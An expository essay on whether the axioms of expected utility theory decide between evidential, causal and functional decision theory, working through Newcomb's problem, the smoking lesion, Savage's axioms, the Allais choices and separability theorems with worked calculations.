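# Do the axioms of expected utility settle how to choose when outcomes depend on one's own choice?

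## The dispute, and what each theory computes in Newcomb's problem

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. Under its standard doctrine, expected utility theory, an agent who is uncertain about the results of her acts should multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, add up the products for each act, and pick the act with the highest total. Much of the doctrine's authority rests on representation theorems. These start from axioms about preferences (for instance, that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and show that an agent who obeys them ranks her options as if she were maximising such a sum.

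Since the late 1960s, philosophers have known of problems in which expected utility theory gives no single answer. In these problems, the agent's choice is evidence for something she cannot cause, or something elsewhere mirrors her choice. Evidential, causal and functional decision theory are all versions of expected utility theory, but their followers choose differently. The axioms are supposed to state what rational preference requires, so one might hope that they decide between the three theories.

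### Acts, states and outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. Her acts are her options, taking the umbrella or leaving it. The states are ways the world may be that affect the result, and an outcome is what she gets from an act in a state. The states must form a partition, which means that exactly one of them is true.

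| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The numbers at the top are her credences, meaning her degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers in the cells are utilities, which measure how strongly she prefers each outcome. Writing Cr for credence and U for utility, the expected utility of an act A is

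EU(A) = Σ Cr(S) × U(A, S),

where the sum runs over the states S. Taking the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. She should take it.

The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, as well as their order. If the utilities 0, 5 and 10 are changed to 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep their ranking, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. Decision theorists work out the gaps from preferences between gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

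The umbrella table can use the same credence in rain for both rows because carrying an umbrella neither changes the weather nor gives the agent any evidence about it. When acts and states are connected, she needs a probability for each state on the supposition that she performs a given act, and there is more than one way to suppose this. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine an agent who can take a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Anyone who learned that she had taken the $1 would guess that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she were to take the $1 with everything else as it actually is, she would just end up with less money. A decision theory therefore needs a rule for supposing, though in most decisions the choice of rule makes no difference because the candidates all give the same probabilities.

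### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which the theories recommend different choices, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the closed box if and only if the forecast was that she would one-box. Nothing she does now will change the contents.

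| | The closed box is empty | The million is there |
|---|---|---|
| Closed box alone | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Suppose that her utility is linear in money, with a dollar counting as one unit, and that the predictor is right with probability 0.9 whichever act she takes. Her credence that the million is there is then 0.9 given that she one-boxes and 0.1 given that she two-boxes. Nozick gave no figure and spoke only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also has a 90% predictor, but its figure is the probability of the act given the prediction, whereas the 0.9 here is the probability of the prediction given the act. The two are equivalent only if the agent initially thinks the two predictions equally likely.

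In evidential decision theory, to suppose an act is to condition on it: the agent adds "I do A" to her evidence and works out what she would then believe. The weights in the sum are conditional credences, where Cr(S | A) is Cr(S and A) divided by Cr(A):

EU(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) × U(A, S).

- One box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000.
- Two boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000.

Philosophers call this quantity the news value of an act, because it measures how glad the agent would be to learn that she was going to perform it. With a predictor that is 90% accurate, one-boxing has a much higher news value than two-boxing. It has the higher news value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, which is barely better than a coin flip.

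A causal decision theorist considers what the act would bring about. In one early formulation the weights are credences in conditionals of the form "if I were to do A, S would obtain", which logicians write A □→ S:

EU(A) = Σ Cr(A □→ S) × U(A, S).

The agent's act does not influence a prediction already made. So her credence that the million would be there if she one-boxed equals her credence that it would be there if she two-boxed, and both equal q, her unconditional credence that it is there.

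- One box: q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0 = 1,000,000q.
- Two boxes: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000.

Two-boxing scores exactly 1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever q is. It also dominates one-boxing, meaning it has the better outcome in every column of the table.

An agent who is certain that she will two-box should have q = 0.1, since that is the chance that the predictor got her wrong. Her causal expected utility for two-boxing is then 101,000, the same as its news value. Evidential and causal theorists therefore agree about the value of two-boxing, the act she is going to perform, but disagree about the value of one-boxing, which is 900,000 on the evidential calculation and 100,000 on the causal one.

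Functional decision theory is the newcomer. Yudkowsky and Soares think of an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function, which takes her beliefs and goals as input and returns an act. A reliable predictor must have worked out, by whatever means, what that function returns. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but it would be odd to imagine one of them giving a different answer while the other, in equally good order, still showed 7336. So when the agent supposes that she one-boxes, she supposes that her decision procedure has that output, and she lets everything that depends on the output vary with it, the prediction included:

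EU(A) = Σ Cr(S | do(output = A)) × U(A, S).

The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention, which sets one variable and recomputes only the variables that depend on it in a dependency graph. If the intervention sets the agent's physical act, the prediction stays fixed, and the result is causal decision theory. The prediction does depend on the output of her decision procedure, so setting that output instead gives the million a probability of 0.9 for "one box" and 0.1 for "two boxes". The expected values are then 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing.

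Somebody has to supply the graph, though. Pearl explains how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares grant that nobody has a comparable account of how to learn what depends on a function's output. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

### Why the problem divides people

Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) includes Nozick's review of the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers. Eighty-nine would take one box and 37 would take both. The rest proposed some way of cheating or thought the set-up impossible. Nozick complained that the two-boxers had barely tried to find the mistake in the opposing argument.

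The argument for one-boxing is based on the track record. Nearly everyone who took one box got $1,000,000, and nearly everyone who took two got $1,000. It seems that anyone who wants money should take one box, if they can choose which group to join.

Two-boxers reply that the record is misleading. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* compares it to the fact that people who fly business class are generally richer than people who fly economy, which is no reason to think that a business-class ticket makes anyone rich. On this view, the rich one-boxers could have had $1,001,000 but took $1,000,000. The chapter also gives an argument that goes back to Nozick. Suppose a friend knows what is in the closed box and wants the best for the agent. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend will advise taking both. The agent already knows what the advice will be, so she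 can follow it even if there is no such friend.

Neither argument is neutral between the theories. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that each way of supposing an act has its own notion of dominance. The claim that two-boxing is better "whatever the box contains" holds the contents fixed while the act varies, and a functional theorist disputes that we should do this. The argument from the record compares different people with different boxes in front of them, and a causal theorist will ask what any one of them could have gained by acting otherwise.

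According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists may accept that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, while holding that one-boxing is still irrational once the boxes are in place. Yudkowsky and Soares find this a strange thing to want from a theory of rationality. They say that the predictor rewards people for what they will do, whatever their reasoning, and that all anyone needs to do to get the million is predictably take one box.

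### The smoking lesion

Functional and evidential theory give the same two values in Newcomb's problem, but they differ in the smoking lesion, an imaginary case from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In this case, smoking does not cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a liking for smoking, so smokers get cancer more often. An agent who would enjoy smoking, and doesn't know whether she has the lesion, must decide whether to smoke.

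Schwarz's chapter gives numbers for a version with a gene in place of the lesion. The utilities are 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −9 for both, and −10 for cancer without smoking. The agent's credence in cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she refrains. Smoking then has a news value of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and refraining has 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so an evidential theorist refrains. A causal theorist uses the same credence in cancer for both acts, which puts smoking ahead by 1, and therefore smokes. A functional theorist also smokes, because cancer does not depend on what the agent's decision procedure returns. The gene, unlike a predictor, does not model her reasoning.

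| | Newcomb: one box | Newcomb: two boxes | Lesion: smoke | Lesion: refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 900,000 | 101,000 | −7 | −2 |
| Causal | 1,000,000q | 1,000,000q + 1,000 | 1 − 10c | −10c |
| Functional | 900,000 | 101,000 | 1 − 10c | −10c |

The smoking lesion case is a weaker objection to evidential theory than it looks. If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice the desire, and once she has taken it into account, acting on it gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Her credence in cancer is then the same conditional on smoking as on abstaining, so evidential theory favours smoking. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Yudkowsky and Soares also object that in a population of evidential theorists nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and cancer. They call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers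 to drop it. The case does at least show that the functional and evidential formulas differ.

### Three expected utility theories, and two senses of "settle"

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that derives both credences and utilities from preferences between acts. Savage's theory weights utilities by plain credences in states, as in the umbrella table. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory instead weights them by credences conditional on the act, and it became the standard form of evidential theory. Nozick's 1969 paper presented a conflict between dominance and expected utility computed in Jeffrey's way.

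In response, Robert Stalnaker suggested the causal formula with conditionals in a letter to David Lewis in 1972. Gibbard and Harper developed it in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978) from the idea that a rational person asks, of each act, what would happen if he performed it. Skyrms in 1980 and Lewis in 1981 put the causal information into the states themselves. Lewis's states are "dependency hypotheses", full accounts of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. By 1986 Armendt had counted four versions, the fourth being Howard Sobel's. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the founders disagreed mainly about how to read the conditionals and how definite the facts are about what would have happened, and that their formulas coincide when those facts are fully definite.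 Functional theory followed in 2017, though Yudkowsky and Soares list several people who had explored similar ideas before them.

In all of these theories, an act's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability on the supposition that the agent performs the act. The theories differ only in the kind of supposition they use. James Joyce, who in 1999 proved a representation theorem general enough to cover both causal and evidential theory, described the rivals as "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". Yudkowsky and Soares quote that remark with approval and hold that the theorem also covers their theory.

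Whether the axioms settle the dispute depends on what "settle" means. The axioms might entail one theory, so that anyone who accepts them is committed to a particular way of supposing an act. Or they might only rule out some theories, because their followers' preferences violate the axioms, and be compatible with several others.

Describing two agents who obey every axiom but choose differently in Newcomb's problem is enough to refute the claim of entailment. Joyce's theorem suggests that such agents exist, at least for his axioms. But Savage, Jeffrey and Joyce use different axioms, about preferences between different kinds of things, so an answer for one set need not hold for another. To rule a theory out, someone has to find a decision problem in which a follower of the theory has preferences that break an axiom, and then persuade her that the axiom is worth keeping. A causal theorist who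 is sure about two-boxing may well prefer to give up the axiom.

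## How separability over events yields expected utility, and where the theorems stop

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the simplest of the representation theorems in the 1940s. They took probabilities for granted and derived only utilities. Their theorem, like Savage's, relies heavily on an axiom of separability. Separability over events means that if two options have the same results in some states of the world, what happens in those states makes no difference to which option the agent prefers.

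### Ranking lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent ranks lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery too. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C leads to A with probability p and otherwise to C, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. Four axioms constrain the agent's ranking.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
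- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: she prefers A to B if and only if she prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p above 0.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of A and C is worse than B.

Independence is the separability axiom here, since both mixtures contain the same chance of C. According to the theorem, an agent obeys all four axioms if and only if she ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Only the zero and the unit of the function are arbitrary.

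The proof constructs the utilities from the traveller's preferences. She likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. Between two lotteries that offer only Cardiff and Amsterdam, she must prefer the one with the higher chance of Cardiff. For example, suppose one lottery gives a 90% chance of Cardiff and the other gives 50%. Their outcomes can be matched so that both give Cardiff with probability 50% and both give Amsterdam with probability 10%. In the remaining 40%, the first gives Cardiff and the second gives Amsterdam. By independence, her preference between the lotteries depends only on that 40%, so she must prefer the first.

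Next, continuity guarantees that for Bangkok, or any other city she ranks between the gamble's two outcomes, some chance of Cardiff makes her indifferent between the city and the gamble. That chance is the city's utility, which was 0.75 for Bangkok.

Now take a lottery with a 0.4 chance of Bangkok and a 0.6 chance of Amsterdam. Independence allows us to replace Bangkok with the gamble she finds equally good, which leaves a 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. But 0.3 is also the expected utility of the lottery we started with. The same trick turns every lottery into a Cardiff–Amsterdam gamble whose chance of Cardiff equals the lottery's expected utility, and we already know that she prefers higher chances of Cardiff. (The trick treats a two-stage lottery as the same thing as a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities.)

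So the theorem applies to someone who already has lotteries to rank. A person facing Newcomb's boxes chooses between two acts, and none of the four axioms converts "take only the closed box" into a list of outcomes with probabilities.

### Savage's axioms

Savage started from a set of states, a set of outcomes and a preference ranking of acts. He defined an event as a set of states and an act as any function from states to outcomes. For example, "take the umbrella" is the function that yields "dry but encumbered" in every state. The ranking covers all such functions, including some that nobody could perform, such as staying dry and unencumbered whatever the weather.

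*The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann 2023) states Savage's first three axioms in modern notation. Here f, g, h and h′ are acts, x and y are outcomes, and f_E h is the act that has f's results if the event E occurs and h's results otherwise. f ≽ g means that the agent considers f at least as good as g. An event is null if she never cares what happens in it.

- P1: the ranking is complete and transitive.
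- P2: f_E h ≽ g_E h if and only if f_E h′ ≽ g_E h′.
- P3: if E is not null, then x ≽ y if and only if x_E h ≽ y_E h.

P2 is separability over events. If two acts agree outside an event E, replacing their common part h with another common part h′ must not change their ranking. P3 requires that a better outcome be better whichever event it occurs in.

Three more axioms complete the list for acts with finitely many different outcomes. P4 requires that if the agent would rather bet on event A than on event B for one prize, she has the same preference for any other prize. P5 requires that she prefer some outcome to another. Under P6, if she prefers f to g, the states can be divided into events so small that changing what either act yields in any one of them does not affect her preference.

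Savage proved that an agent who obeys P1 to P6 ranks acts by the sum of credence times utility, as in the umbrella table. He also proved that the agent's credence function is unique, and that the utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) recounts that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had already shown how to elicit credences from preferences, but under auxiliary assumptions about utility.

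### The Allais choices

P2 has been controversial since 1953, when the economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which many people violate it. Johanna Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) presents them as draws from 100 lottery tickets. The first choice is between A and B, and the second is between C and D.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
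| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people choose B, the sure million, over A, and then choose C, which has a slightly lower chance of a much bigger win, over D. But A and B pay the same on tickets 1–89, and so do C and D. On the other 11 tickets, A matches C and B matches D. So by P2, anyone who prefers B to A must prefer D to C.

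No choice of utilities is consistent with the popular pattern of preferring B to A and C to D. If u(5) is the utility of $5 million, and so on, then preferring B to A requires 0.11 × u(1) to exceed 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0), once the common 0.89 × u(1) is subtracted from both sides. Preferring C to D requires the reverse inequality.

Defenders of P2 can say that the table omits the bitter disappointment of drawing ticket 100 after turning down a sure million, and that $0 with this disappointment is a worse outcome than plain $0. Thoma replies that we can imagine an agent who cares only about money and still has the Allais preferences. She is irrational according to expected utility theory, but it is hard to see which of her aims she is failing to serve. Thoma thinks the best argument against such an agent is that she does worse by her own standards in some series of choices, and that even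 this argument fails. It belongs with the other arguments from exploitation and planning.

Daniel Ellsberg objected to P2 on different grounds in 1961. He argued that some situations are too uncertain for any single assignment of probabilities, and that even a fully rational agent shouldn't maximise expected utility in them.

Whether or not these objections succeed, evidential, causal and functional decision theorists agree about the Allais choices. The draw doesn't depend on the agent's choice or give evidence about it, so all three use the same probabilities, given by the tickets. Since all three maximise expected utility, they must reject the popular pattern.

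### From separability to a sum

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that a rule about ignoring common results leads to addition. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Separability* introduces the result with a person looking for a flat, who ranks lists of size, location and rent. Her preferences are strongly separable if her ranking of two lists never depends on what is in the positions where they agree. If her preferences are also complete and transitive, and meet a technical condition for infinite sets, she ranks the lists by a sum of values, one for each position. An act is also a list, with one position for each event.

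Suppose exactly one of three events will happen. Write an act as ⟨a, b, c⟩, where a, b and c are the values of its outcomes under the three events, each measured on a scale for that event. We want scales on which the better act always has the higher total, a + b + c. The sign ~ means that the agent is indifferent between two acts.

1. In each event, pick an outcome to count as 0. In the first event, pick a better outcome to count as 1.
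2. Use the gap between them to mark out the second event's scale. The outcome that counts as 1 there is the one for which ⟨0, 1, 0⟩ ~ ⟨1, 0, 0⟩, the outcome that counts as 2 is the one for which ⟨0, 2, 0⟩ ~ ⟨1, 1, 0⟩, and so on. The third event has the same contents on both sides, so separability lets us put anything there: ⟨1, b, c⟩ ~ ⟨0, b + 1, c⟩.
3. Mark out the third event's scale with the same gap, so that ⟨1, b, c⟩ ~ ⟨0, b, c + 1⟩.
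4. Both ⟨0, b + 1, c⟩ and ⟨0, b, c + 1⟩ are now as good as ⟨1, b, c⟩, and hence as good as each other. They agree in the first event, so by separability any a can replace the 0 there. One unit more in the second event is therefore always worth one unit more in the third.
5. Extend the first event's scale by requiring ⟨a + 1, 0, c⟩ ~ ⟨a, 1, c⟩. By step 4, ⟨a, 1, c⟩ ~ ⟨a, 0, c + 1⟩. So ⟨a + 1, 0, c⟩ ~ ⟨a, 0, c + 1⟩, and any b can replace the common 0.

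Units can now move between events without making the act better or worse. We can therefore compare ⟨2, 0, 3⟩ with ⟨1, 3, 0⟩ by moving all the units in each act into the first event and comparing 5 with 4. Starting with a smaller gap between outcomes lets us handle fractions of a unit. The construction assumes that the outcomes are varied enough for us to find a matching outcome at each step.

Step 4 needs a third event because it compares the second and third events while changing the contents of the first. With only two events, separability is much weaker. It requires only that a better outcome in one event improve the act, whatever the other event contains. Suppose each of two events can have outcome 0, 1 or 2, and an agent always prefers higher numbers. She is indifferent between ⟨1, 0⟩ and ⟨0, 1⟩, and among ⟨2, 0⟩, ⟨1, 1⟩ and ⟨0, 2⟩, but she prefers ⟨2, 1⟩ to ⟨1, 2⟩. Her preferences are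 separable, but they have no additive representation, because her indifferences would make every step on both scales the same size and so give ⟨2, 1⟩ and ⟨1, 2⟩ the same total. To exclude such agents, the theorem for two events requires a stronger condition called double cancellation: if ⟨a, b⟩ ≽ ⟨a′, b′⟩ and ⟨a′, b″⟩ ≽ ⟨a″, b⟩, then ⟨a, b″⟩ ≽ ⟨a″, b′⟩.

All three events also have to matter to the agent, since a null event can't serve as a third position. Savage always has enough events that matter, because P6 lets him divide the states as finely as he likes. The Newcomb table has only two columns, but this isn't an obstacle if the full set of states also specifies the results of coin tosses and other irrelevant facts.

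Terence Gorman, another economist, showed in 1968 that one needn't assume separability for every group of events. If two overlapping groups are separable, and all their parts matter, then the events that belong to just one of the two groups are also separable. With three events, it is enough to assume separability for the first and second together and for the second and third together.

The value of an act f with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ in n events is then

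V(f) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ).

The converse is much easier to prove. *Rating criteria, risk measures, and risk consistency* (2025) gives the argument for financial losses, and it works for any outcomes. Subtract the value of g_E h from the value of f_E h:

V(f_E h) − V(g_E h) = Σ [v_s(f(s)) − v_s(g(s))], summed over the states s in E.

The common part h cancels out, so changing it can't reverse the ranking. Any theory that scores acts with such a sum satisfies P2.

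### Splitting the values into credence and utility

So far the formula contains no probabilities. Each v applies to one event, and the functions for different events need not resemble each other. An extra $1,000 might add a lot if the agent loses her job and very little if she keeps it. The v's might even rank two outcomes differently. P3 rules this out by requiring every v to rank the outcomes in the same order, but the sizes of the gaps between outcomes can still vary irregularly from event to event.

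P4 regulates the gaps. Suppose that the agent doesn't mind whether a prize x depends on event A or on event B, where y is what she gets if she loses. In terms of the sum,

v_A(x) − v_A(y) = v_B(x) − v_B(y).

By P4, the same must be true of every other prize, so v_A and v_B have the same gaps throughout. P6 allows us to divide the states into any number n of events between which she is indifferent in this way. Apart from constants that make no difference to the ranking, all n events share one value function. Call it U/n. An event that consists of k of the small events then has the value function (k/n) × U. The fraction k/n is her credence in the event and U is her utility function, so

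v_E(x) = Cr(E) × U(x).

Finer and finer divisions fix the credences that are not exact fractions.

But preferences determine only the products of credence and utility. In the umbrella example, we could say that the agent's credence in rain is 0.5 rather than 0.6, and that every outcome has 1.2 times its old utility if it rains and 0.8 times if it doesn't. The products and her ranking of acts would stay the same. According to *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* (2026), Edi Karni has argued that Savage's axioms are compatible with utilities that depend on the state in this way. The credence function is unique only if we add the assumption that she should be described as having the same utilities in every state.

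### Does a representation give anyone a reason to maximise?

*Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg 2011) argues that even if we accept that assumption, the theorems can't show that anyone ought to maximise expected utility. They establish that if an agent's preferences obey the axioms, we can represent her as a maximiser, but it doesn't follow that she is one. We can also represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, though it isn't one.

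In one of their examples, Jones has a glass of aged single malt in front of him. Given his beliefs and desires, drinking it has the highest expected utility, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. He violates no axiom as long as his preferences match those of some possible expected utility maximiser, such as one who disapproves of drinking. Yet he is acting against his own credences and utilities, which expected utility theory prohibits.

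To close the gap, the argument must also assume that if a credence function and a utility function represent an agent's preferences, they are her real credences and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg object to this assumption both as an empirical claim and as a definition. As a claim about psychology, they argue, it has no evidence for it, and beliefs are tied to fear, memory and perception as well as to preference. If "credence" and "utility" instead mean whatever the theorem delivers, everybody who has them maximises expected utility automatically, so there is no point in recommending it.

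A defender could draw the weaker conclusion that people should choose as if they were maximisers. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this adds nothing to the axioms, which the argument already assumes. I think this understates the theorem's value a little, because it is useful to know in advance that no other way of scoring acts will satisfy all the axioms. But that is not an independent argument for the axioms.

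David Christensen's defence replaces the psychological premise with a norm. If an agent is more confident of B than of A, she ought to prefer getting a prize if B is true to getting the same prize if A is true. Christensen then argues that only probabilistic credences can fit preferences that obey the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg point out that the norm concerns only the order of her credences. For instance, replacing each credence p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2 turns 0.5 into 0, 0.75 into 2 and 0.9 into 8. The new numbers keep the same order but don't behave like probabilities.

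Lyle Zynda accepts this and concludes that only the order is real, so the different sets of numbers are different notations for one state of mind. On this view, we can no longer say that someone thinks A much more likely than B, or that she is more confident than her neighbour. Meacham and Weisberg think we need such facts to explain ordinary behaviour, including why people take longer to think about some bets than others.

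These objections count equally against all three theories, since none of them can be justified by representability alone. They also make it harder to use the axioms to show that someone is irrational. A one-boxer may have the same preferences as a causal theorist with a strange dislike of the extra $1,000. To find out which theory she follows, we have to know what she actually believes and wants.

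### The sure-thing principle as dominance

Savage's axioms might seem to settle Newcomb's problem more directly. Savage motivated them with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win, so he decides to buy without knowing which. Savage called this reasoning the sure-thing principle. He left it informal because a formal version would have required further axioms about knowledge, and he used it to support both P2 and P3. Most later writers identify the principle with P2.

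Assuming P1, Baccelli and Hartmann prove that P2 and P3 are each equivalent to a form of dominance. For P2, f and g are compared one event at a time, with both given the same arbitrary results outside that event. If f is at least as good as g in every comparison, it must be at least as good overall. The form for P3 applies to acts that have a single outcome in each event. If f's outcome is at least as good as g's in every event, f must be at least as good overall, and it must be better if its outcome is better in some event that isn't null.

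The proof that P2 implies its form of dominance is short. It starts with f and replaces f's results with g's, one event at a time. By P2, each replacement leaves an act no better than the one before, and the last leaves g, so g is no better than f.

Baccelli and Hartmann also show that P2 and P3 overlap, and isolate what each adds to the common part. P2 adds that if f does better in one event and g does better in another, the way the agent settles the conflict mustn't depend on what happens outside those events. The Allais choices violate this requirement. The gamble on $5 million does better on tickets 90–99 and the million does better on ticket 100, and people settle the conflict differently depending on what tickets 1–89 pay. P3 adds only that the agent should rank outcomes the same way in an event and in its complement.

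Their most surprising result is that Savage could have replaced P3 with a much weaker assumption, "obvious dominance", under which f is at least as good as g when f's worst outcome is at least as good as g's best, together with a clause about strict preference. Obvious dominance by itself does not apply to Newcomb's problem, since the worst result of two-boxing is $1,000 and the best result of one-boxing is $1,000,000. Given P1 and P2, however, it implies all of P3.

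P3 seems to apply, because two-boxing has the better outcome whatever the closed box contains. The dominance form of P3 then requires the agent to prefer two-boxing. Does a one-boxer therefore violate Savage's axioms?

### Scoring a prospect and assigning one

Someone who takes only the closed box violates the axioms if that act just is the function that yields $0 when the box is empty and $1,000,000 when it is full. But P1 to P6 constrain preferences between functions, so somebody first has to decide which function represents which act. An evidential theorist can agree that, of two bets on the contents of somebody else's box, the one that pays $1,000 more either way is better. She denies that her own choice between one box and two is a choice between bets of that kind.

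It helps to put everything on neutral tickets, whose draw has nothing to do with the predictor. The predictor is still 90% accurate and the utilities are still linear, and the agent is a causal theorist who is sure she will two-box.

| Prospect | Tickets 1–10 | Tickets 11–90 | Tickets 91–100 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, evidential or functional | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | 900,000 |
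| Two boxes, all three theories | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 101,000 |
| One box, causal | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | 100,000 |

If we offered the three rows to the three theorists as ordinary lotteries, they would all rank them in the order shown. They can share one preference ranking of prospects that satisfies every axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The ranking can also satisfy Savage's axioms if we replace the tickets with a spinning pointer, because his axiom P6 requires infinitely many states. The theorists disagree about whether "take the closed box" belongs with the top row or the bottom one.

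So a decision theory uses supposition to assign a prospect to each act, and then scores the prospects, which is the step the axioms concern.

Sjölander (2026), a recent paper in statistics titled *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes the same division in other terms. It describes a population with a system of equations, each of which gives the causes of one variable. In the smoking lesion problem, evidential theorists compare the average utility of people who smoke with that of people who don't. Causal theorists delete the equation for smoking, set everyone to "smoke" and then to "don't smoke", and compare the two averages. Both maximise an expected utility calculated from the same equations, although in practice each agent has to use her own model of them. To say which theory is better, Sjölander has to add a standard of performance, based on how a whole population would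 fare if everyone followed a given theory. Sjölander complains that philosophers often declare one theory right about Newcomb's problem without stating such a standard.

The axioms also do not specify what an outcome includes. A doctor might mind more about a death after treatment if the patient would have survived without it. Her utilities then depend on what would have happened as well as on what did. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that such preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms if each outcome lists the result of every available decision. Ordinary utilities, which depend only on the actual result, require a further axiom.

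Giving up separability doesn't settle how to assign prospects either. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a rule that permits the Allais choices. In one version, the score of a two-outcome gamble is the utility of the worse outcome plus p² times the difference in utility between the two, where p is the chance of the better one. This gives the top row of the table a score of 810,000, the middle row 11,000 and the bottom row 10,000. An evidential theorist who adopts the rule still takes one box, and a causal theorist still takes both.

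A causal theorist may object that the assignment was never so open, because Savage's states are meant to be beyond the agent's influence. Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* describes them as "outside of the control of the agent", which is why each act can come with just one prospect. But none of P1 to P6 states this condition, and the theories interpret it differently. The agent cannot causally influence the contents of the closed box, yet her credence about them changes when she conditions on her choice. So whether they can serve as states depends on whether a state must be causally or evidentially independent of her choice, and using different states can reverse the verdict.

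## How the choice of states can reverse the verdict

A student who would rather not study for an exam draws up the following table. The utilities come from Schwarz's chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*.

| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Whether she passes or fails, she is better off not having studied, so she puts her books away. By Savage's formula, if her credence in passing is p, the expected utility of not studying exceeds that of studying by 4p + 6(1 − p), which is positive for every p.

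But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't, and Savage's formula allows only one credence per column. If she uses a different credence in each row, studying comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. This is no longer Savage's formula, though, and to keep that formula she has to change the states.

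| | Passes either way (0.2) | Passes only if she studies (0.7) | Fails either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

The credences assume that studying never makes her fail. Each column now has one credence, the values are again 0.1 and −0.6, and not studying no longer dominates.

The first table is consistent with P1 to P6, and it would work for two bets on somebody else's exam. The student makes her mistake before the axioms apply, when she uses that table for her own two options.

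### Two kinds of independence

Savage's formula needs states that are independent of the acts, and Schwarz's chapter distinguishes three kinds of independence. An act and a state are logically independent if every combination of them is possible. The student's states meet this condition, since she could study and still fail, so logical independence is not enough. An act and a state are evidentially independent if Cr(S | A) = Cr(S), so that learning of the act would not change the agent's credence in the state. They are causally independent if the act has no influence on whether the state obtains.

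"She passes" depends on studying both evidentially and causally. In most decisions the two kinds of dependence occur together, but one can occur without the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. This is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but it doesn't affect the next toss.

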